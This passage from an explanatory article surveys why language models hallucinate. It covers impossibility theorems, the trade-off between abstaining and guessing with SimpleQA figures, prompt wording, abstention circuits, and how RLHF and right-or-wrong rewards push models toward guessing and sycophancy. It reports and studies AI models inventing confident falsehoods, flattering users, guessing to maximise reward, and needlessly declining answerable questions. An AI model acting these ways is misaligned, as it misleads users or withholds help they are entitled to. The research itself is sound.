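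Excess confidence in this sense can accompany a correct answer, and Karpowicz states that the theorem doesn't prove the output must be false. One of his examples is a model that knows two countries were negotiating over trade but not how the talks ended. It could invent a deal that cut tariffs by 15%, or report the negotiations and admit that it doesn't know the outcome. His objection to the honest answer is that people may find it irritating and less satisfying than the invented one. That is a real commercial problem, but it doesn't make an honest answer impossible.

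### A program that never hallucinates

Kalai and colleagues answer the claim that hallucination is inevitable with a counterexample. They describe a program that answers questions from a fixed database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and uses a calculator for well-formed sums such as 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never hallucinates.

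It also accepts any text and always returns text, so it meets the diagonal argument's definition of a language model. The argument therefore applies, and the model's output will differ from some ground truth infinitely often. But in nearly all of these cases it will have said "I don't know". The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether such a reply is a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues are right that it isn't, in the ordinary meaning of the word.

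The program is nearly useless as a general assistant, but it is still a counterexample to the claim that every possible system must hallucinate. It doesn't show that a system with the range of a current chatbot could avoid hallucinating.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by allowing each input a set of acceptable outputs instead of a single correct one. They prove that, for some choice of these sets, every computable model errs on infinitely many inputs. But they object that this result does not show how often errors occur.

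Suppose users ask question number 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on without end. A model that gets the first 20 questions right and all the others wrong makes infinitely many errors, but a user would see a wrong answer only about once in a million questions.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable training method can push the probability of hallucination below any chosen level, whatever the ground truth. This requires the following conditions:

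- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions that users will ask.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable.
- Every possible question has at least one acceptable answer. For a question that mathematics can't settle, the acceptable answer can be that it can't be settled.
- There is enough training data. To know in advance how much is enough, one also needs a guarantee about how rare long questions are.

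The training method in the proof is rote memorisation. The program stores each training question with its answer and returns an empty reply to any other question. Only finitely many questions exist below any given length, so with enough data the program will have stored nearly every question that users ask.

For an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, "enough" means more than 10³⁰ training examples by the formula in the proof. Suzuki and colleagues don't propose training a model on this much data. They assumed nothing about the structure of language so that their result would cover the same worst cases as the diagonal argument. They also show that no method can do much better without such assumptions. Real language has structure, which should reduce the amount needed, but the theorem doesn't establish by how much.

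The result undercuts the claim that the diagonal argument explains hallucination in practice. The diagonal argument is compatible with an error rate arbitrarily close to zero, so if a chatbot gives false answers, the cause must lie in its data or its training method. But the result's proof requires more data than any developer has. A dataset that large would already contain nearly all the birthdays a model might be asked about.

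### When the future differs from the training data

The condition that users' questions resemble the training questions can also be disputed. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), Bowen Xu, who was not involved in the 2024 paper, rejects the diagonal argument for three reasons. It counts every error as a hallucination. It relies on infinitely many inputs, whereas real models accept only texts of limited length. It also allows only one right answer per question, although most answers can be worded in several ways and "I don't know" is not simply wrong.

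He still thinks that hallucination is inevitable, because a system in an open world will meet situations that its past doesn't prepare it for. He gives the example of Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same time every day and concludes that it always will be, until it is slaughtered. He argues that an error about something in the training data can in principle be corrected, but an error in generalising beyond that data cannot. Training a second model to catch such errors doesn't solve the problem, because the second model has to generalise too.

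A system could avoid these errors by abstaining whenever a question is new, but Bowen Xu thinks this would sacrifice too much capability. A system that knows 1 + 1 = 2 and x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2, even if nobody has told it the answer.

His example also shows where the argument is too broad. The answer to 1 × 2 follows from the rules, so a system that derives it runs no risk from a changing world. The turkey's conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence, but it could have truthfully said that food had come every morning so far. Induction can always fail, but a system can present its result as a forecast instead of a fact. The open-world argument does establish that nobody can guarantee a low error rate on future questions from past data alone.

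### What a system that never errs must leave unanswered

If a system can always say "I don't know", the question is how often it has to. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) answers this for yes-or-no questions. In its setup, a system always stops and replies Yes, No or Abstain, and only a wrong Yes or No counts as a hallucination. A system is *sound* if it never hallucinates, and it *covers* a set of questions if it answers Yes or No to every question in the set.

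His example comes from logic and uses a consistent formal theory that contains enough arithmetic, such as the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Some sentences are provable in the theory, some are refutable (their negations are provable), and, by Gödel's theorem, some are neither. The system should answer Yes to every provable sentence and No to every refutable one, and it may abstain on the rest, but no computer program can do this.

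The standard argument, in outline, supposes that such a program exists. Logicians know how to construct a sentence φ that the theory proves to be equivalent to "the program does not answer Yes to φ". Now run the program on φ:

- If it answers Yes, the theory can prove that it did, since this is a finite computation that anyone can retrace. That refutes φ, so the right answer was No.
- If it answers No or abstains, the theory can prove that it didn't answer Yes. That proves φ, so the right answer was Yes.

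Either way, the program has failed. If it abstains, it avoids a false answer but leaves out a provable sentence it was supposed to cover.

Imamura states the result for any *computably inseparable* pair of sets, A and B. The sets have no members in common, and a program can list the members of each, but no program can separate them by accepting everything in A and rejecting everything in B. A system that answered Yes throughout A and No throughout B would separate them, so it can't exist. Imamura doesn't claim the mathematics is new, since Raymond Smullyan published the inseparability of provable and refutable sentences in 1958, but the application to abstention is new.

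A sound system must miss infinitely many of the settled questions. If it missed only finitely many, adding a table of their answers would produce the program that can't exist. But any particular question can be answered, because adding its answer to a sound system gives a better system that is still sound. The theorem therefore doesn't set a point at which progress has to stop.

The loss also depends on requiring a reply. Suppose a program searches through all possible proofs, answering Yes when it finds a proof of the sentence and No when it finds a refutation. It never errs, and it eventually answers every settled question. On an unsettled question it runs forever, and however long users wait, they can't tell whether an answer will ever come. Imamura shows that even this kind of program fails for harder pairs of sets.

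The theorem does not apply to some parts of mathematics, such as Presburger arithmetic and the elementary theory of the real numbers, where an algorithm exists that answers every question correctly. In Presburger arithmetic, the algorithm can take so long that a practical system would still have to give up on some questions, but only for lack of time. The theorem also does not apply to a bot that answers questions about parking permits. Because it deals only with the worst case, it gives no estimate of how often a real system would need to abstain.

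### Producing new statements

People often ask language models for new text, such as a list of ideas or a piece of code, rather than a yes-or-no answer. They want variety as well as correctness. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed a mathematical model of this task in 2024. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) describes it as a game.

A "language" in this game is any infinite set of strings, thought of as all the valid things to say. The generator and its opponent both know a collection of candidate languages. The opponent secretly picks one as the target and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that each eventually appears. After each string, the generator must produce a new one, and if that string is outside the target, it is a hallucination. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces is valid.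 It has unlimited computing power, but it sees only valid examples, and nobody tells it when it makes a mistake.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can succeed for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered first, second, third and so on. This was surprising, because for some of these collections it is impossible to identify the target language. The generator can succeed without identifying the target because it only has to produce strings that belong to it.

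A generator that avoids invalid outputs can also miss many valid ones. Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and the opponent reveals 12, 24 and 36. The target could be the multiples of 12, 6, 4, 3, 2 or 1. A cautious generator continues with 48 and 60, which are valid in every case. If the target is all whole numbers, the generator is using only a twelfth of the valid outputs. In this collection, later examples will show that the target is broader, and the generator can correct this. In other collections, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator keeps moving to narrower sets, and its output can be a vanishing share of the target.

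The severity of the conflict depends on how breadth is measured. Kalai and colleagues summarise the early results as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a generator that has to produce the full range of valid strings can't also avoid invalid ones. A milder measure ranks the target's strings, for example by importance, and takes the fraction of the top n that the generator produces as n grows. In earlier work, Kleinberg and Wei proved that one generator can guarantee a fraction of one half for every countable collection while still making only finitely many errors. No generator can guarantee more in general, because the opponent uses up valid strings at the same speed. If a generator produced three strings for each one revealed, the benchmark would be three quarters.

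A generator can cover a good fraction of the target overall and still miss an entire topic or style. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also measure coverage within every sufficiently large region of the target. For some countable collections, the best guarantee on this measure is zero. When strings vary along two or more dimensions, there may be no single best generator, because better coverage of one possible target means worse coverage of another. A designer then has to decide which targets matter most.

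### Errors that never stop

In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) change the rules to allow infinitely many errors and limit only the long-run share of steps at which they occur. Their results concern uncountable collections, which are too large to list even in an infinite sequence.

Their first construction is a tree that forks in two at every level. The node at depth d holds d strings, and a language consists of all the strings along one endless path from the root. Once the opponent reveals one string from a node, the node's other strings must be valid too, so the generator can safely output them. After the opponent has revealed all of them, the generator has to guess which branch the path takes next, and the opponent can always choose the other one.

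So no generator can ever stop making errors, but the errors become rarer as the nodes get bigger. The first 100 nodes take 5,050 steps and cause 100 errors, a rate of about 2%. The first 1,000 nodes take 500,500 steps and cause 1,000 errors, or about 0.2%. In the long run, the rate approaches zero.

Panigrahi and colleagues build a hierarchy by changing the size of the nodes and the number of forks. For every rate above zero, there is a collection for which that is the lowest rate any generator can achieve. In the most extreme case, the target can be any infinite set of whole numbers. The opponent keeps revealing a number larger than any that has come up so far, and the generator never produces a valid string.

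A similar hierarchy holds for breadth and errors together. For any breadth up to one half and any error rate above zero, there is a collection for which exactly those values are the best possible. Allowing more errors doesn't always increase breadth. For one collection, a generator can stop making errors after a finite time but can't guarantee more than a vanishing share of the target, and allowing further errors doesn't improve that guarantee.

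A fork in the tree is like a birthday that appears nowhere in the training data, because nothing earlier helps to predict it. But the game does not allow the generator to abstain, and a system that could abstain at each fork would make no errors. The hierarchies also disappear for countable collections. Any set of valid statements that a program can recognise is described by that program, which is finite, so there are only countably many such sets. For these, error-free generation is eventually possible, though nobody can say how long it will take to get there.

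### Do real systems meet the premises?

| Result | Premise it needs | Does real use meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: every model hallucinates | One model must give the single right output in every computable world | No. Only one world matters, and users can accept several wordings or "I don't know" |
| Shi and colleagues: failure on the halting problem | The model must settle whether any given program stops, and refusing counts as failure | Rarely. A programmer can usually live with "I can't tell" |
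| Karpowicz: excess confidence | The model's parts compete or disagree over a fact, under a chosen way of accounting for confidence | Possibly often, but the result doesn't concern falsehood |
| Suzuki and colleagues: errors can become negligible | Correct and sufficient training data that matches users' questions | No. Data contain errors, questions change, and the amount required is far too large |
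| Imamura: a sound system can't cover everything | The system always replies, never errs, and must cover all settled questions in a rich theory | Partly. Mathematicians do ask such questions, but nobody needs an answer to all of them |
| Panigrahi and colleagues: unavoidable error rates | An uncountable collection, a hostile opponent and no option to stay silent | No, if the system may abstain |

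The theorem by Guo and Li assumes limited memory, which every real system has, and their experiments on synthetic and real data fit its prediction. But the theorem shows that some confident falsehoods are an efficient use of limited memory, not that they are unavoidable. A developer can use a larger model, keep the facts in an external database, or accept a model that remembers fewer facts and abstains more often.

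## How much does a model lose by declining to guess?

A model that abstains more often gives fewer false answers, but it also loses the guesses that would have been right. The better it can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, the fewer right answers it loses. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points, and "I don't know" scores zero. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. This is more than zero when

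p > L/(1 + L)

The value on the right is the *confidence threshold*, t. A model scores highest if it answers when its confidence is above t and abstains when it is below.

With a penalty of 1, as in the net score of AA-Omniscience, the threshold is 50%. A threshold of t corresponds to a penalty of L = t/(1 − t), so the penalty is 3 for a threshold of 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input.

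No single penalty suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift.

Accuracy, the main score usually reported, sets L to zero, so the threshold is also zero and any guess is better than abstaining. A random date for an unknown birthday will occasionally earn a point, but "I don't know" never will. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because at least one of them must have some chance of being right.

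"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also reviews ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations, so even there a made-up answer can score higher than admitting ignorance.

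SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, counts wrong answers separately from questions not attempted. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) describes the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as possible and doesn't attempt those it isn't confident about. But people often quote only a model's accuracy on SimpleQA. The research group Epoch AI runs a revised version with a prompt that discourages abstention. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, the prompt begins "This is a guessing game, not a test." Discouraging abstention is reasonable for measuring how much a model knows, but it can't show whether the model recognises what it doesn't know.

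Accuracy doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined ones. On SimpleQA, o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini, another small OpenAI model, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but it gave 56 more wrong answers per 100 questions.

Kalai and colleagues then told both models always to make their best guess. GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. The model is the same in both tests, so the difference comes from caution, not knowledge. By declining when it was unsure, GPT-5-mini had given up about 6 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 56 wrong ones.

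### An invented example

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. Sixty are on familiar subjects, where it is right 95% of the time, and 40 are on unfamiliar ones, where it is right 10% of the time. If it answers everything, it gets 57 + 4 = 61 right and 3 + 36 = 39 wrong. If it abstains on the unfamiliar questions, it loses 4 right answers and avoids 36 wrong ones.

This assumes that the model can tell which questions are unfamiliar. Suppose instead that its confidence does not distinguish the two groups, so it abstains on 20 unfamiliar questions and 20 familiar ones. It still declines 40 questions, but loses 21 right answers and avoids only 19 wrong ones.

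| Policy | Right | Wrong | Score if L = 1 | Score if L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 61 | 39 | 22 | −56 |
| Abstain on the 40 unfamiliar questions | 57 | 3 | 54 | 48 |
| Abstain on 20 unfamiliar and 20 familiar questions | 40 | 20 | 20 | −20 |
| Abstain on 40 questions at random | 36.6 | 23.4 | 13.2 | −33.6 |

With a penalty of 1, the confused model would score slightly higher by answering everything. With a penalty of 3, abstaining on some questions raises its score, but never answering would raise it further, to zero.

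*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) measures this ability as the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. In the example, this share is 90% for the good signal and 47.5% for the confused one. Random abstention gives 39%, which is the model's error rate. The paper also separates out changes in the answers, since a method that corrects a wrong answer removes an error without leaving a question unanswered.

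Even the good signal leaves three wrong answers among the 60 familiar questions. If the model can't distinguish them from the 57 right answers, it can remove them only by abstaining on all 60. Removing these last few errors therefore loses far more right answers per error than removing the others.

### What four models lost on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues measured this trade-off by testing four leading models of 2025 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered every question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The reasoning is that a model that knows a fact should repeat it, while one that is guessing will often answer differently the second time.

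The paper reports accuracy and the score at a penalty of 1. Subtracting the score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. All figures in the table, except those in the last column, are percentages of the questions. Rounding could shift each figure by about a point.

| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Share of withheld answers that were right |
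|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 10 | 19 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 | 30 | 19% |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 13 | 32 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 3 | 10 | 23% |

Each model avoided roughly two to four wrong answers for every right answer it lost. The check is therefore worthwhile for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right answer does good. But it makes all four models look worse on a leaderboard that counts only accuracy, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this discourages developers from adopting such methods.

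The loss is much larger than in the invented example with the good signal. Gemini 3 Pro lost about one right answer for every two wrong ones it avoided, because it sometimes answered correctly on one attempt but not the other. After the check, the four models still got between 9% and 20% of all questions wrong. In those cases the model usually gave nearly the same wrong answer twice, or did not detect that its answers differed.

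The check also takes more time and money, since each question needs two answers and a comparison. Kalai and colleagues chose it for its simplicity and note that some other methods are more effective or cheaper. They used each model's default settings and didn't equalise costs, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the models. All four are now out of date, and newer models may lose more or fewer correct answers for each error they avoid.

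### Stating the penalty in the question

Exam candidates can adjust to the marking scheme because the instructions explain it. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models the scoring too, and call a question that includes its scoring rule an *open rubric*. They give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. If abstaining earns 0.75, a guess is worth making only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. This is the penalty rule on a different scale. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a right answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

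They repeated the SimpleQA experiment with the scoring rule stated. The next table gives the scores, in points per 100 questions, at a penalty of 1.

| Model | Penalty unstated | Penalty stated | Unstated, with consistency check | Stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

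For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, stating the penalty improved scores about as much as the consistency check did, using a fraction of the compute. Adding the check improved all four scores further.

Claude Opus 4.5 answered 46% of the questions correctly when the instructions said that errors carried no penalty, and 37% when they didn't mention scoring. Its usual caution lowered its accuracy by nine percentage points, so accuracy measured without the no-penalty instruction depends on both what the model knows and how willing it is to guess.

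With no penalty, the consistency check also raised accuracy by one or two points instead of reducing it. This result is less impressive because the researchers changed the method. They instructed the model never to abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. The result still supports their main argument that the same model can guess in an exam and hold back elsewhere if it is told which situation it is in.

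All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the check, every model scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so it would have done better to abstain on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the model's answers were right, even though it was instructed to answer only when more than 75% confident.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction doesn't add that a wrong answer loses nine points. The developer therefore has to choose a default threshold. In its published guidance, OpenAI ranks correct answers first, no answer second and wrong answers last, but doesn't say how much better each is than the next. These three categories also leave out hedged replies such as "I would guess 1987", which may be more useful than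 a flat assertion or a refusal.

### Wording matters more than the numbers

Other tests suggest that models respond much more to how abstention is offered than to the stakes. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with stated penalties from 1 to 100. The models almost never abstained at any penalty, and as it rose, their scores soon fell below what they would have earned by never answering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) ran a similar test on models without retraining them. According to Moon's summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the abstention rate barely changed as the penalty rose. Scores improved when the researchers afterwards applied a threshold to the models' stated confidence.

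These results differ from those of the SimpleQA experiment, where abstention did rise with the threshold. The type of question may explain part of the difference. SimpleQA questions are about obscure facts, and a gap in knowledge may be easier to recognise than a mistake in a chain of reasoning.

Moon used the wording from the SimpleQA experiment on 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less often at the higher threshold.

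Models also sometimes declined a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stayed the same. One version did this on 40% of the questions.

So a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is estimating its chance of being right. With the extra line and a 50% threshold, the final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions. When Moon made it answer those questions, it got 32% of them right, so it had missed about 155 right answers by declining.

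Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was right and asked them to apply the threshold to it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond when Moon supplied the probability, but they still barely changed how often they abstained on ordinary questions. Moon didn't test any leading commercial models, so the size of these failures may not carry over to the best current systems.

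A more elaborate prompt can make abstention more selective. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, asked models to state their confidence and told them that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining earned 0.4. With these payoffs, a model should answer only if it is more than 70% confident. The prompt also listed five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers used a second prompt to make it give its best guess, so they could count the right answers it had withheld.

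On PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about little-known subjects, GPT-5 mini got about 45 questions in 100 right and 52 wrong with a plain prompt. With I-CALM, it got 36 right and 20 wrong. It kept 81% of the answers it would have got right and withheld 64% of those it would have got wrong. With I-CALM, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave about 8 fewer right answers and 22 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, while Llama 3 8B gave 9 fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong ones.

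Telling the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain worked much less well. GPT-5 mini then gave fewer than half of the right answers it would otherwise have given, and Llama answered only 0.2% of the questions. Asking for a confidence figure seems to keep models from declining quite so often. When Zong and colleagues removed that request from the I-CALM prompt, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25%.

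Even so, none of the three models scored well under the payoffs in the prompt. The answers they gave were right 65%, 68% and 49% of the time, all below the 70% threshold, so each would have scored higher by always abstaining. They also barely responded to changes in the payoffs. In a version without the five principles, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have made GPT-5 mini answer only when it was more than 99% confident, but it still withheld just under half of its wrong answers, as before. When abstaining was worth 40 points and a right answer only 1, the best policy was never to answer, but the model still gave two thirds of its right answers.

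Another option, discussed in the next section, is to reward the model for abstaining during training. A third is to have software outside the model set the threshold, which works only if the model gives a usable estimate of its chance of being right.

### Can a model tell when it doesn't know?

Kadavath and colleagues proposed two such estimates in 2022, as Moon recounts. For P(True), the researcher shows the model its own proposed answer and reads off the probability it assigns to that answer being correct. For P(IK), short for "I know", an extra trained component estimates whether the model knows the answer, before the model gives one.

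Moon tried P(True) as an external threshold, after adjusting it on questions with known answers. The 12 small models averaged about 47% correct when they had to answer every question. The threshold produced the following results.

| Threshold | Questions answered | Right, among those answered | Right answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% | 33 |
| 75% | 17% | 82% | 14 |
| 90% | 4% | 89% | 4 |

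At a 50% threshold, the models kept about two thirds of their right answers. To get close to 90% reliability, they had to give up more than nine tenths of them. A perfect confidence signal would have kept all 47 at any threshold, so these losses measure how poorly P(True) separates right answers from wrong ones in models of this size.

The adjustment also didn't transfer reliably. When Moon fitted it on trivia questions and applied it to PopQA with a 75% threshold, the models answered 29% of the questions and scored lower than if they had answered none. A confidence estimate that is well calibrated on one kind of question can be far too high on another, and a developer can't collect labelled examples of everything users might ask.

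In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team studied the internals of one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and reported that it tended by default to decline questions about people, but that recognising a name suppressed this tendency. The model could then hallucinate when the name was familiar but the requested fact about the person wasn't.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before writing its first word, a model scores every possible token. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure". The sign of this margin matched whether the model answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

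The test questions came from three collections that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Some unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin ranked the answerable one higher 81% of the time on average, where chance would give 50%. So the models carry information about whether a question can be answered. Yet the margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

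Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of the components they examined. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening the abstaining components up to threefold lowered the rate at which the models answered unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but raised the rate at which they abstained on answerable ones from 32% to 42%. Like moving a threshold, this trades one error for the other without improving the signal.

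The signal itself did improve when the researchers trained a small separate network to read the activity of these components. The network chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 81% of questions, compared with 69% for the model's own margin, and needless abstention fell from 32% to 13%. On two sets of questions that it hadn't seen in training, the network chose correctly about 7 percentage points more often than the margin did. Some of the apparent loss from abstaining is therefore avoidable, because these models contain more information about their limits than they use.

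Nguyen and colleagues tested only whether a question could be answered at all. A question about a stranger's birthday has an answer, but a model may never have learned it or may have learned it wrongly. The results don't show how well the same components would detect that kind of ignorance, which SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience test.

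## Does training on human preferences and rewards reduce guessing?

Training on human preferences and rewards can reduce guessing if it scores a wrong answer below "I don't know". Human preferences do this only where the people judging can spot the error, and training that marks answers only as right or wrong teaches models to guess. In experiments, mostly on small models, rewards that penalise errors more than abstentions have sharply reduced false answers. They usually reduce the number of correct answers too, and a badly chosen reward can produce a model that refuses nearly everything.

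### How RLHF works

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Developers usually first train a pretrained model on example replies written by people, which is called supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning. The model then writes several answers to each of many prompts, and human raters say which they prefer.

People can't judge every answer in a long training run, so developers use the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score, r. They fit it so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for A predicts that raters will choose it about 73% of the time.

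In the last step, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. It tries to maximise

average r − β·KL

KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that change. Without the penalty, the model could start producing odd text that the reward model overrates.

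This procedure can make a model guess almost every time, even when raters only mildly prefer guesses. Suppose someone asks for a stranger's birthday, and the starting model answers "I don't know" half the time and makes up a date the other half. The raters can't check the date, but 73% of them prefer it to "I don't know" because it looks more helpful, so the reward model scores it one point higher. The formula's best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the total to 100%. If β is 0.5, the trained model makes up a date 88% of the time. If β is 0.1, it almost always does.

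Raters who knew the birthday would push the model the other way, using the same algorithm.

### Errors that raters can and cannot see

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for the older GPT-3. OpenAI measured this on tasks such as summarising, where raters can check the answer because it should contain only what is in the input.

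This improvement seems to have come from the demonstrations rather than from human preferences. A version of InstructGPT trained only with supervised fine-tuning made up less information on these tasks than the final model did, so the reinforcement learning stage seems to have reversed part of the improvement.

InstructGPT still made up facts and missed false premises, and it sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. The hedging suggests that raters don't always favour confidence. If they value caution, the reward model learns to reward it even when it isn't useful.

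Raters may also reward agreement instead of truth. Researchers call a model *sycophantic* if it tells users what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), studied the reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2. In one test, they sampled many answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest, which imitates the effect of training. Claude 2's reward model consistently picked more sycophantic answers than a version designed to resist sycophancy did.

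Optimising harder had mixed effects. It increased two kinds of sycophancy: tailoring feedback on a text to the user's opinion of it, and repeating a user's mistake. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the reward model sometimes scores a sycophantic answer above a truthful one.

Newer work suggests that raters are less easily fooled than they seemed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons, including Chatbot Arena, and took into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreeing was appropriate. The paper also cites a 2026 analysis by Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets. In another study, Cheng and colleagues found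 that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their personal relationships.

A small bias in the comparisons can still matter because optimisation amplifies it, as in the birthday example. If users trust the flattering version more, a developer who listens only to users also has little commercial reason to remove the flattery.

Confidence is hard to separate from quality because answers that sound sure are often right, so raters have good reason to prefer them. But a reward model trained on those preferences can't distinguish a sure right answer from a sure wrong one unless it has learned the fact itself. Language models hallucinate most about obscure facts, which raters are unlikely to know and the reward model is unlikely to have learned.

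### The loss of calibration

GPT-4 became less calibrated after reinforcement learning, as noted earlier, but it did not lose knowledge. According to *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its average score on multiple-choice exams was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. Some individual scores changed much more. Its score on a chemistry olympiad paper rose from 51.7% to 63.3%, while its score on the writing portion of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, fell from 90.9% to 84.1%.

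Kadavath and colleagues, who proposed the P(True) estimate, had already seen the same problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They attributed it to reinforcement learning, which tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. They also found that they could remedy it simply by dividing the model's raw scores by a "temperature" of 2.5 before turning them into probabilities. For a choice between two options, this lowers a confidence of 99% to about 86%.

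Adjusting the temperature largely fixed calibration on several tasks. It can't correct a wrong answer, because it doesn't change which option the model ranks first. But the improvement shows that RLHF had distorted the model's information about its own limits without erasing it. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't repair.

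Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning harmed it significantly and that subsequent RLHF made it little worse. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compared several versions of the same models and found the worst calibration after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Further fine-tuning improved calibration.

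The format of a conversation may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when it comes from the user.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward teaches guessing

A program can check the answers to some questions, so developers don't need raters for them. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known result, or run tests to see whether code works. Much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning that rewards models for passing these checks.

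The simplest reward scheme gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Guessing then scores higher on average than abstaining, as it does on benchmarks that count only accuracy, so the model learns to guess.

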